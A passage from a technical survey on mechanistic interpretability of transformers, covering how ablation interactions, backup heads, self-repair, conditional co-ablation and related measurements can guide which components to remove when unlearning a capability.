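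Chen and colleagues used two forms of activation patching to tell the gates apart without testing every pair. *Noising* runs the model on the original prompt and replaces one activation with its value from an altered prompt. *Denoising* runs the model on the altered prompt and restores one original activation. Noising one input of an OR gate has no effect because the other still works, but restoring one input is enough to bring the behaviour back. Noising either input of an AND gate breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one does not bring it back. Both methods detect the inputs of an ADDER gate. A connection that only noising finds is therefore probably part of an AND gate, and one that only denoising finds is probably part of an OR gate.

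Researchers tested AND, OR and ADDER gates on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small by removing either one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. The OR gates almost always joined connections with the same function, much like parallel routes in a cell, and the AND gates joined connections with different functions, much like serial routes.

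The method can't show how common each type of gate is. The proportions varied with the algorithm used to find the circuit, and the sorting works only if noising and denoising select about the same number of connections. If noising selects many more, for example, some additive connections will look like parts of AND gates.

### How the scale changes the score

The last two rows of the table disagree about both the AND gate and the ADDER gate. The two expectations differ by

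$$f_a f_b - (f_a + f_b - 1) = (1-f_a)(1-f_b),$$

which is the product of the two separate losses. For fitness values of 0.9 and 0.8, the difference is only 0.02. For 0.5 and 0.4, it is 0.30, because the multiplicative expectation is 0.20 and the additive one is an impossible −0.10. If the real result is 0.10, the interaction is negative on the first scale and positive on the second. Only a result above both expectations or below both has a clear sign.

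Yeast geneticists usually multiply the effects of two separate knockouts to predict their combined effect. The human map compares the logarithm of each knockout's effect with and without the chosen gene, which is equivalent because adding logarithms multiplies the original numbers. The two maps' cutoffs are still not comparable. The human map's cutoff is a score beyond 0.3 on a logarithmic scale, with a false discovery rate below 10 per cent.

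There is no standard scale for measuring the combined effect of two ablations in a language model, but some scales are easier to justify than others. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so if two components influence the answer only directly, their effects on the logit margin should roughly add, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. Adding changes in log-probability is equivalent to multiplying the corresponding probability ratios. If two ablations separately cut the probability of the right answer to 0.9 and 0.8 of its original value, the log-probability falls by 0.105 and 0.223. The sum, about 0.329, corresponds to cutting the probability to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of its original value.

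Accuracy needs a correction for guessing. Suppose a model scores 85 per cent on questions with four options, and ablating either of two components lowers this to 55 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so each ablation removes half of the model's 60-point advantage over guessing. If the losses are independent, ablating both components should leave a quarter of that advantage, for a score of 40 per cent. Without the correction, the expected score would be $85 \times (55/85)^2$, or about 36 per cent, and a measured score of 40 per cent would wrongly look like a positive interaction.

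### Interactions hidden in single ablations

Even the measured effect of a single component can contain an interaction. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, treat the component as one part of a pair and everything that bypasses it as the other. Let $Y$ be the model's performance, such as its logit margin. The first subscript shows whether the prompt is original (1) or altered (0), and the second shows which prompt the component's activation comes from. The interaction is then

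$$\text{INT} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}.$$

Noising measures $Y_{11} - Y_{10}$ and denoising measures $Y_{01} - Y_{00}$, so INT is the first minus the second. As with $\varepsilon$ on the additive scale, a negative value means the component and the rest of the model can partly replace each other.

In GPT-2 small, restoring one head that copies the right name (denoising) raised the logit margin by 2.575, but removing it from the intact model (noising) lowered the margin by only 0.294. Its interaction is therefore −2.281, and it ranks first of the 144 heads by denoising but twelfth by noising. Denoising also misses most of the nine heads that help the model notice which name occurs twice. All nine are in the top 26 by noising, but only one is by denoising, because the altered prompt contains no repeated name and restoring one of these heads has little effect.

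The size of the interaction also depends on how different the two prompts are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B,$$

where $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes in the output of the component and its bypass, and $\bar H$ measures how sharply the response of later layers curves. If those layers respond linearly, the interaction is zero. If the prompts differ by only one small detail, both changes are small and so is the interaction. For grammatical agreement in GPT-2 small, where one word changes between singular and plural, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996). For name completion in GPT-2 medium, with three unrelated names in the altered prompt, the correlation was 0.15.

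Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no measurable interactions in 99 of 129 such models. A method that works on compiled models may therefore fail on a model that learned its computation in training.

Measuring each component's INT takes only about twice as many model runs as noising alone, but it doesn't show which other component is involved. It also can't replace pair tests for finding backups, because three of four heads with the expected negative score barely interacted with the group they seemed to duplicate.

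Pair tests in GPT-2 small also show that a negative score does not always mean that two heads are on parallel routes. Some heads detect a repeated name, and later heads steer the model away from it. All 36 pairs with one head from each group had positive scores, from 0.004 to 0.503 on the scale of $\varepsilon$, as expected for steps of a single route. Two other heads push the model towards the wrong name, so removing either one improves its answers. But they also depend on the steering heads. After one steering head was removed, removing one of the harmful heads improved the margin by only 0.62 instead of 1.25. This pair's score is therefore negative, even though one head depends on the other.

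### Interactions among three or more components

The effect of ablating a larger set $C$ is the sum of the separate effects plus an interaction for every smaller group within it, and for the whole set. Let $Y(R)$ be performance after ablating the components in $R$, and $Y(\emptyset)$ the intact model's performance. Then

$$Y(C) - Y(\emptyset) = \sum_{i \in C}\big[Y(i) - Y(\emptyset)\big] + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq C \\ |T| \geq 2}} \varepsilon(T), \qquad \varepsilon(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,Y(R).$$

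This is the decomposition of Vaidyanathan and colleagues with the signs changed to match $\varepsilon$. For two components it gives the additive score. For three it gives

$$\varepsilon_{abc} = Y_{abc} - Y_{ab} - Y_{ac} - Y_{bc} + Y_a + Y_b + Y_c - Y_{\emptyset}.$$

Measuring pairs of removals may not be enough. If any one of three parallel routes can perform the task, performance stays at 1 until all three are removed. Every pair then has a score of $1 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 0$, and the triple has $0 - 3 + 3 - 1 = -1$.

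The four critical neurons of Llama-3.2-1B are a real example. Removing all four raised the model's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, by 11.4. Removing any one raised it by at most 0.03, and removing any three by at most 0.33. If removing two never lowered the loss, at least 87 per cent of the total damage comes from the four-way interaction.

The two components removed can also be whole groups. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 26 heads of the name-completion circuit lowered the logit margin by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone. The interaction is +2.52. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name when it is ablated.

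The *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, condenses all these interactions into one number per component. It measures how much performance improves when the component joins a group of others, averaged over every possible group:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ components and $v(S)$ is performance when only those in $S$ are working. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied this to Inception-v3, an image classifier. Removing the 30 filters (groups of neurons that look for the same visual pattern) with the highest values effectively destroyed its accuracy. For 700 components, an exact calculation would involve about $5 \times 10^{210}$ groups, so researchers estimate the values from samples. Ghorbani and Zou's sampling method concentrates on finding the components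 with the largest values.

Unlike a single ablation, the Shapley value gives credit to a component that has a backup. But it divides each interaction equally among the components involved, so it doesn't show how they are arranged. In the table of gates, A and B each have a Shapley value of 0.5 in all three columns. A developer couldn't tell from these values alone whether removing one component would disable the behaviour completely, partly or not at all.

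### Overlapping effects in a single-cell model

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of individual cells instead of text. In an earlier experiment, Kendiukhov had ablated 20 pairs of sparse autoencoder features, with the two features in each pair related to the same biological pathway. The joint effect on later features was always smaller than the sum of the separate effects, with a median ratio of 0.74. In the new study, Kendiukhov ablated eight sets of three features in 200 cells each. The ratio averaged 0.59 for the seven sets that each came from a single pathway and was 0.56 for the set that mixed two pathways. Of 5,000 measured effects on later features, 94.1 per cent were smaller than the sum and only 0.14 per cent were larger.

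A ratio below 1 means that the separate effects overlap, so ablating the second feature repeats part of what ablating the first has already done. This could happen if the two features point in similar directions in the model's activity. Kendiukhov calls this pattern redundancy, but it is different from having a backup. When one component can take over from another, losing either one alone does little and losing both does much more, so the ratio is above 1.

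The results also don't support Kendiukhov's conclusion that Geneformer has no logic gates that require several of these features at once. An ideal AND gate would have a ratio of 1/2 for two features and 1/3 for three, because ablating any one feature does as much damage as ablating all of them. Ratios below 1 are therefore compatible with partial AND gates. Such ratios are evidence against OR gates, but only among these few features in a model that doesn't process language.

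### The cost of testing pairs

The 700 attention heads and MLP blocks of Llama-3.2-3B form

$$\frac{700 \times 699}{2} = 244{,}650$$

pairs. With 200 prompts for each of six tasks, testing them all takes about 294 million forward passes. On the processor that needed an hour and a half for the single ablations, this would take about 22 days, which is affordable with several processors. Testing all 57 million sets of three would take about 14 years, and testing all 26 billion pairs of MLP neurons more than 6,000 years.

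Interaction scores also need more data than single effects. Each score combines four measurements, so if their errors are independent and equally large, its error is twice that of one measurement. Halving that error would take four times as many prompts. Using the same prompts for all four measurements reduces the error, because differences in difficulty between prompts partly cancel out. Even if no pairs really interacted, about 12,000 would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold on each task by chance.

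Geneticists greatly reduce the number of tests by choosing which pairs to test. The human map covers pairs between a few hundred genes and all the others. A developer could choose 20 components that seem important for the target capability and pair each with every other component. That makes 13,790 pairs and would take about 29 hours on the same processor. Lin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025), in *Functional modules predict cancer-relevant genetic interactions in mammalian cells*, used patterns from yeast to choose two groups of genes likely to contain many interactions, and tested every pair within each group in eight cancer cell lines. A developer could likewise test all pairs among components with similar functions, where Chen and colleagues found most OR gates. Either method can miss interactions outside the chosen pairs. If the developer uses single ablations to list the important components,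 the list will leave out both members of an OR gate.

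## Finding backup components before removal

Backup components may keep a capability working even after a developer removes every component that looks important in single ablations. The best-studied case is the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, called the *indirect object identification* circuit. Three attention heads, the *name movers*, write most of the signal for the right name into the residual stream. Eight *backup name movers* do the same job weakly. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong and colleagues zeroed these heads in different combinations and measured the logit margin between the right and the wrong name, which is 2.57 in the intact model.

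| Heads removed | Sum of the separate losses in margin | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone reduces the model's margin by about a tenth, but removing both reduces it by half. The two groups' interaction score is −0.72 on the additive scale. With all eleven heads removed, the model still completes 71 per cent of the prompts correctly.

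About half of the repair comes from heads that nobody had labelled as backups. Gong and colleagues also calculated how much each group of heads adds directly to the margin. Before the name movers are removed, they add 2.52 and the backups add 0.57, while the other 133 heads together reduce it by 0.77. After the removal, the backups add 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and the other heads add 0.39, a gain of 1.17.

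### Earlier work on self-repair

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that researchers found all the early cases of self-repair by ablating something and looking for what changed. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who mapped the name-completion circuit, noticed in 2023 that when they ablated the name movers, the backups contributed more and the two heads that normally push the model towards the wrong name pushed less. In the same year, McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B and found that later layers partly made up for the loss. They called this the *Hydra effect*.

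In 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced some self-repair to the final normalisation of the residual stream. If removing a large component shrinks the stream's size from 10 to 9, normalisation makes every remaining contribution 11 per cent larger, even though no other component has changed. They also found *anti-erasure* neurons in late MLP blocks, which normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less once the head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

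These findings did not establish whether a compensating component starts doing something new after another component is removed, or responds in its usual way to a weaker input. The answer affects which components a developer should remove.

### Conditional co-ablation

The method of Gong and colleagues resembles the human genetic interaction map, with a set of components missing instead of one gene. The experimenter first chooses a *primary set* of components known to produce the behaviour, such as the three name movers. The next step is to ablate every other component in the intact model, one at a time, and record how much the model's predictions change. The experimenter then removes the whole primary set, repeats the single ablations in the damaged model, and ranks the components by how much their effect has grown. For component $u$ and primary set $S$, the score is

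$$\text{growth}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\emptyset} - z_{\{u\}}\big),$$

where $z_M$ stands for the logits of all possible next tokens after the components in $M$ have gone. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change $v$ in those logits:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $i$, and $\bar v$ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting $\bar v$ is necessary because raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the model's predictions.

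The invented figures below show why the method needs both measurements.

| Component | Effect with primary set present | Effect with primary set removed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Head that matters in any case | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Idle head | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Head that works on the primary set's output | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

The backup ranks first only in the growth column. It looks the same as the idle head in the intact model, and in the damaged model it ranks below a head that was already important before the damage.

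Ablating the primary set as a group also captures interactions among three or more components, which pair tests miss, and it takes less computation. With 141 candidates and three name movers, co-ablation needs 283 ablated runs over the prompts, while testing every candidate with each name mover separately needs 567. Scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

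### Why a dormant backup is invisible in the intact model

Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on one component at a time in the intact model can reliably find a backup that is completely dormant. Their proof uses a toy model with the output

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w,$$

where $w$ is the contribution that produces the behaviour, $a_b$ is the activation of the backup, and $q$ is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it is not. While $q$ is 1, the factor $(1-q)$ is zero, so the backup's activation has no influence. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and its gradient is zero. A component that has no connection to the output can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same ablation effect. Any score calculated from these three quantities must therefore give both components the same value. When $q$ falls to 0, the backup supplies the whole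 of $w$ and the unconnected component still does nothing.

This result doesn't rule out methods that compare components with each other. For example, *co-activation* looks for heads whose output tends to be large on the same prompts as the name movers' output. It finds the known backups almost as well as co-ablation does, without removing anything. Real backups also needn't be completely dormant, since the eight in GPT-2 small already add 0.57 to the intact model's margin.

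### How well co-ablation finds known backups

The table compares several ways of ranking the 141 candidate heads. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Effect of single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient estimate, intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of single ablation, name movers removed | 0.758 |
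| Co-activation, intact model | 0.93 |
| Growth in the gradient estimate | 0.938 |
| Growth in the ablation effect (co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the intact model with the damaged one, since a gradient estimate that uses the same comparison works about as well as real ablation. Even with a score of 0.941, the top of the list contains many mistakes. Only four of the eight backups are among the first eight heads, and six are among the first 20. Ranking by the ratio of the two effects instead of their difference puts all eight in the first 20.

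This test is somewhat circular, because Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads responded. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing anything, by looking for heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy what they attend to, but contribute little in the intact model. Three of the five heads on this list were documented backups. Co-ablation scored 0.983 on the new list, while single ablation scored 0.444.

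General damage to the model does not expose the backup heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, loss of margin and size of the change to the predictions. When they used these in place of the name movers as primary sets, the score for finding the backups averaged 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Changes in normalisation don't explain the result either. Holding normalisation at its values from the intact model raised the score to 0.983, because it reduced the apparent growth of other heads more than that of the backups.

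To test whether the chosen heads compensate for the loss, the researchers removed the name movers and then *froze* the eight top-ranked heads, holding their outputs at their values in the intact model. The frozen heads still contributed their normal output but could not respond to the removal. This lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. But freezing the heads chosen by the gradient estimate lowered it by 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup. Freezing can therefore show that a set of heads matters after the loss, but a larger drop doesn't mean the set contains more of the backups.

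### Other circuits and larger models

Outside this list of eight heads, the evidence for co-ablation is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested four primary sets in GPT-2 small, each with three forms of prompt, and froze each candidate head separately to estimate how much it contributed to the repair. The rank correlation between these estimates and the co-ablation scores was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123. It was 0.204 for the name movers and 0.030 for heads that detect a repeated token.

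They also tested eight larger models on copying. *Induction heads* let a model continue a repeated passage by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. The researchers removed each model's four strongest induction heads together with ten more heads chosen by co-ablation. In all eight models, this did more damage than removing the same four with ten random heads, by an average factor of 6.7. With the best gradient estimate, calculated in the intact model, the factor was 6.9. Many of the heads that matter here are presumably not dormant, in which case an ordinary screen would find them.

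### The dose account

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most compensating components are always active, rather than switched on by an ablation. In their view, such a component opposes a signal in proportion to the signal's strength, so an ablation that weakens the signal also reduces how much the component opposes it.

They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether a statement was true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. In every model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the *core*, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of ablating the core, they set its activation to a chosen *dose* $\lambda$ of its normal signal:

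$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta.$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement itself. At a dose of +1 the neuron behaves normally, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has its activation on the partner.

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the neutral value is 3. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which makes it signal "false" more strongly than it would on the false statement itself. On the false statement the dose is +1.5, which strengthens the correct signal. Zero ablation therefore makes the neuron signal "false" in both cases instead of removing the signal. Mean ablation comes closer to a dose of 0, but its dose also varies between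 pairs. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation of one name mover gave a dose outside the natural range of −1 to +1 for 40 per cent of prompt pairs.

At each dose, the researchers measured the contribution of other parts of the model, mainly single neurons. They replaced a neuron's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how much the margin for the right verdict fell. A positive contribution supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. For most neurons the results were close to a straight line, which they call the *affine law*:

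$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what neuron $r$ contributes when the core's signal is neutral, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the neuron responds to that signal. A neuron with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a *counterweight*, and one with a positive $\gamma_r$ is a *relay*. One counterweight in Mistral-7B has a fitted $\text{own}_r$ of −0.39 and $\gamma_r$ of −0.40, so it contributes about −0.79 when the core works normally, −0.39 when the core's signal is neutral, and almost nothing when the signal is reversed.

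Of 81 directions that the core could influence (neurons or small parts of a head's or MLP block's output), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold for other components, because the researchers chose directions whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake". They fitted the lines to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9 per cent of a direction's range. Beyond −1, the response flattened.

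### Comparing the two accounts

If the primary signal weakens gradually, a dormant backup should stay at its resting level until much of the signal has gone and then rise. A counterweight should instead respond from the start, in proportion to the loss.

Gong and colleagues ran a version of this experiment. They reduced the name movers' output in four equal steps and measured the average margin the model lost when they also ablated a backup.

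| Output of the name movers removed | Extra loss from ablating a backup |
|---|---|
| None | 0.047 |
| A quarter | 0.062 |
| Half | 0.076 |
| Three quarters | 0.090 |
| All | 0.104 |

The loss rises by 0.014 or 0.015 at every step, so the increase is almost exactly linear, as the dose account predicts. But these figures are averages, and several heads that each switch on at a different level could produce a similar line.

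Ahmad and colleagues examined single heads in the same circuit. They swapped the signal of two name movers and looked at the ten later-layer heads described in earlier work on name completion. Seven followed the affine law, all with negative slopes. One of the heads that favour the wrong name was by far the strongest. A negative slope alone doesn't distinguish the two accounts, because a backup that takes over from the name movers would also have one. The shape of the response is better evidence, and it was nearly a straight line for all seven.

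Head 6 in layer 10 fits neither account well. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup because its direct contribution to the margin rises from 0.07 to 0.21 after the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues found no measurable response in their main analysis, but they did find one in an alternative version. The experiments also differ, since one removed three name movers and the other swapped the signal of two.

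In the four larger models, a slightly curved line predicted the half doses more accurately than the straight line did. Ahmad and colleagues also say that their results don't rule out components that become active only after an ablation. On present evidence, compensation is mostly gradual, and both strengthened support and weakened opposition contribute to it.

### What to remove along with the primary set

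If the compensating components are backups that support the capability, the developer should remove them together with the primary set. Removing a counterweight, however, can strengthen the capability. The Mistral neuron described above still contributes −0.39 when the core is neutral, so removing it would strengthen the right verdict, and would do so even more in the intact model. A developer who removed every component that responded to the loss of the core would therefore remove some that suppress the capability.

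Co-ablation scores can't distinguish these cases because $\mathcal{E}$ squares the changes in the logits. A large score means a component has become more influential, whether it helps or harms the target capability. The developer therefore also needs to measure how ablating each candidate changes performance on that capability once the primary set has been ablated. Only candidates whose ablation lowers performance are worth removing. This check reuses the co-ablation runs, so it takes almost no extra computation.

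The ranking can also miss components that oppose the capability strongly in the intact model and only weakly afterwards. Their influence shrinks, so their growth is negative and they rank last. In the name-completion circuit, weakened opposition may be a large part of the 1.17 that heads outside the documented backups regained. Removing such components would not prevent this repair, because it would remove all of their opposition. The developer would instead have to remove more of the components that still support the capability.

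Evidence about collateral damage is limited. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with eight other heads and measured how much the model's predictions on unrelated text changed, using *KL divergence*, which is zero for identical predictions. It was 0.09 with the documented backups, 0.14 with the heads chosen by co-ablation and 0.24 with random heads. Backups for this task therefore seem relatively safe to remove, but the test did not cover other tasks individually. Neither research group tried to remove a broad capability such as chemistry, or retrained a model afterwards to see whether the behaviour returned.

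### Redundancy without repair

A capability can survive the loss of a component even if no other component changes to compensate. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) studies an idealised model in which each component adds its own term to a score, unaffected by the others. Suppose the correct score is positive for prompt A and negative for prompt B. A fixed part of the model adds 0.2 to both scores, and two components each add 1 for A and −1 for B.

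| Components left | Score for A | Score for B | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.2 | −1.8 | Both |
| Either one | 1.2 | −0.8 | Both |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | Only A |

Each component seems to have a backup when judged by accuracy, but the components' effects on the score add, with no interaction. Activation patching makes each component look decisive, because copying one component's value from A into B raises the score for B from −1.8 to 0.2 and reverses the answer. Khemais proves that patching measures the difference between a component's values on the two prompts, while ablation measures its value on one of them, and that neither measurement sets a limit on the other.

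This kind of redundancy can't explain the name-completion results, where the losses in margin aren't additive. But it is a good reason to measure backups by margin or log-probability rather than accuracy.

The last row of the table shows *conditional collapse*. With both components gone, the model gives the same answer to both prompts, so it is always right about A and always wrong about B. Khemais proves that the two scores meet at exactly their original average only if the removed contributions cancel out over the pair and none of the remaining components distinguishes the prompts. Missing one relevant component can therefore leave some of the distinction in place. A developer who sees accuracy fall to 50 per cent on a two-choice test should also check whether the model is guessing or repeating one answer.

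The proofs assume that components don't interact. Khemais tested the predictions on small transformers trained on artificial tasks. The predictions became less accurate as the interactions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations. A relaxed version of the condition for collapse held for only about one pair in ten, but collapse happened about four times as often.

### Groups of heads found from the weights

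Some backups may be easier to find as part of a larger group. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses only a model's weights to estimate which components can pass information to each other. For a component that writes to the residual stream through matrix $W$ and another that reads from it through matrix $R$, the strength of the connection is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F},$$

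where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is high when the later component reads the directions in which the earlier one writes. For GPT-2 small the whole map takes 15 seconds to calculate. Wang kept 1,051 unusually strong connections between heads, out of 28,512 possible ones, and used a standard clustering method to divide the heads into five communities.

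One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's induction heads. To test it, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by a copy of them, and measured how much better it predicted the copy than the original. Replacing the output of the five induction heads with its average removed 60.8 per cent of this advantage. Doing the same to the whole community removed 94.7 per cent, while doing it to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9 per cent. Communities in five other models, up to Pythia-2.8B, gave similar results.

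Wang describes the other 25 heads as redundant machinery that tests of single heads miss. They could also be earlier steps that the induction heads depend on, or make small contributions that add up. Ablating the 25 heads but not the five induction heads would help distinguish these possibilities, because removing backups would do little damage while the induction heads still worked. A community is also too large to remove as a whole without further tests. This one includes a fifth of the model's heads, among them two of the three name movers.

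Removing a channel that all the copying heads use is even less selective. Wang used the map to find two directions in the residual stream important for copying. Deleting them removed 82 to 96 per cent of the copying advantage in six models, but raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7, and even the smallest of these increases multiplies perplexity by almost four.

### Choosing the primary set

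Co-ablation depends on knowing the primary set, and primary components can be hard to find for the same reason that backups are. The three name movers supply almost all of the margin, but ablating them one at a time lowers it by only 0.1 on average, because other heads compensate. A screen of single ablations could easily rank them below less important heads. Measuring each head's direct contribution to the answer does reveal them, but this works best for components that directly produce the answer. It is less useful for earlier steps, or for a capability such as chemistry that has no single pair of right and wrong tokens.

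The primary set does not have to be complete. Gong and colleagues found the backups about as well with one name mover as with all three. Including unrelated components does more harm than leaving out relevant ones. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. It is therefore safer to start with a few components that clearly matter and add backups as they are found. Each new round can reuse the measurements from the intact model.

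After an ablation screen, one round of co-ablation takes about as much compute as the screen did, which is little for attention heads and MLP blocks but a lot for single neurons. Most of the evidence for co-ablation comes from attention heads, and the only documented list of backups is for one task in a 2019 model. The dose account covers neurons in larger models, but only for judging whether short statements are true.

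## Choosing what to remove and testing the result

No single measurement is enough to decide which components to remove, but a developer could combine several of them into one procedure:

1. Find the components that the whole model depends on, and exclude them.
2. From the rest, keep those whose loss harms the target capability much more than any other task on the panel. If the components are single weights, subtracting one list from another can do this.
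3. Use conditional co-ablation to look for backups, and add those whose loss weakens the target capability.
4. Ablate the whole set at once, and reject it if general performance falls too far.
5. Remove the set permanently, for example by setting its weights to zero.
6. Repeat the measurements on the edited model with new prompts and new tasks.

Researchers have tested most of the steps in this proposal separately on real models, but nobody appears to have run them in sequence. We therefore don't know how much an early mistake, such as a missed backup, would spoil the final result.

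### A worked example

The invented figures below give the drop in each score, in percentage points, after ablating one or two of five components.

| Ablated | Drop in target score | Drop in general score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| D | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 70 | 2 | 68 |
| D and E | 22 | 30 | −8 |

A developer who ranks single components by damage to the target capability would remove C and lose 42 points of general performance. A developer who ranks them by the difference between the target drop and the general drop would remove only D, leaving most of the target capability in place. A, B and E look unimportant.

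Ablating components in pairs reveals backups that single ablations miss. Ablating A and B together lowers the target score by 70 points, although their separate effects add up to only 5, so each is a backup for the other. D and E also back each other up, but for general performance, which falls by 30 points, rather than the expected 3, when both are ablated. D is therefore less specific than it looks, and the developer can remove it only if E stays. These figures support removing A, B and D, and keeping C and E.

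The developer still has to test A, B and D as a set. If D's effect adds to that of the pair, removing all three will lower the target score by 90 points and general performance by 4. But the table has no figures for A with D, for B with D, or for all three. Suppose ablating all three instead lowers them by 88 and 35 points. Then some interaction involving D accounts for 31 points of the general damage, and the developer should remove only A and B. Even if the set passes, removing D makes E essential, so any later change that disables E, such as compressing the model, could lead to a further loss of 28 points.

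Conditional co-ablation would find B if the developer already knew that A mattered. If it started from D, it would probably find neither A nor B, because removing B changes little as long as A works. The developer would then have to test A and B as a pair.

### Finding the set by logic

The published method closest to this procedure is *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It finds one circuit for the material to be forgotten and another for the tasks to be kept, then uses noising and denoising to sort the connections in both into AND and OR gates. A program then labels each component true (keep) or false (change) so that the first circuit fails and the second still works.

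In this notation, where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or", the invented example becomes

$$\text{target} = C \land (A \lor B \lor D), \qquad \text{general} = C \land (D \lor E).$$

General performance has to be true, so C must stay. With C in place, the target is false only if A, B and D are all false. E must then stay, because D has gone. This is the only solution, and it matches the set chosen from the table. (D's effect on the target is additive, but CLUE treats additive connections in the circuit to be forgotten as OR gates, so all of them have to go.)

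If general performance depended on D itself, no combination would satisfy both conditions. CLUE calls such a component a "conflict neuron", although its neurons are whole MLP blocks or matrices inside attention heads. CLUE trains components rather than ablating them. It first trains those that only the target depends on, with forgetting as the sole aim, and then trains the conflict neurons to forget the target while preserving the other tasks.

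Chen and colleagues applied CLUE to knowledge about cyberattacks, dangerous biology and harmful answers to users. They report that it caused more forgetting and less damage to other tasks than earlier methods of choosing what to train. CLUE's logic is cruder than an interaction score because it doesn't account for how much each component matters. The tasks to be kept were narrow: identifying what a pronoun refers to, judging a text's sentiment, deciding whether one statement follows from another, and evaluating logical expressions.

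### Testing the edited model

A low score on the prompts that the developer used to choose the components is weak evidence of removal, because the edited model may fail only on that kind of prompt. A developer removing chemistry should therefore also test chemistry in formats not used in the selection, such as multiple choice, free answers, or a calculation inside a longer problem.

Closely related skills need their own scores. If the general score averages ten tasks, a 40-point loss on one lowers it by only 4 points, the same drop expected from removing A, B and D. Broad benchmarks such as MMLU can help detect wider deterioration, but the developer should also have the model write some ordinary text, because multiple-choice scores can hold up even when the model can no longer write coherently.

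Matched random controls help interpret all these results. In the invented example, the developer would ablate many matched sets of three random components. If those sets did as little general harm as A, B and D, the low collateral damage would not be evidence that the components were well chosen, and only the effect on the target would distinguish the chosen set. When the developer edits a model by training, the equivalent control is to train the same number of randomly chosen weights, with training settings tuned just as carefully.

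### Editing where a model looks up facts

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) ran most of these tests in *Mechanistic Unlearning* to compare ways of choosing which components to change. They removed or replaced facts rather than a broad capability, and trained the chosen components instead of ablating them.

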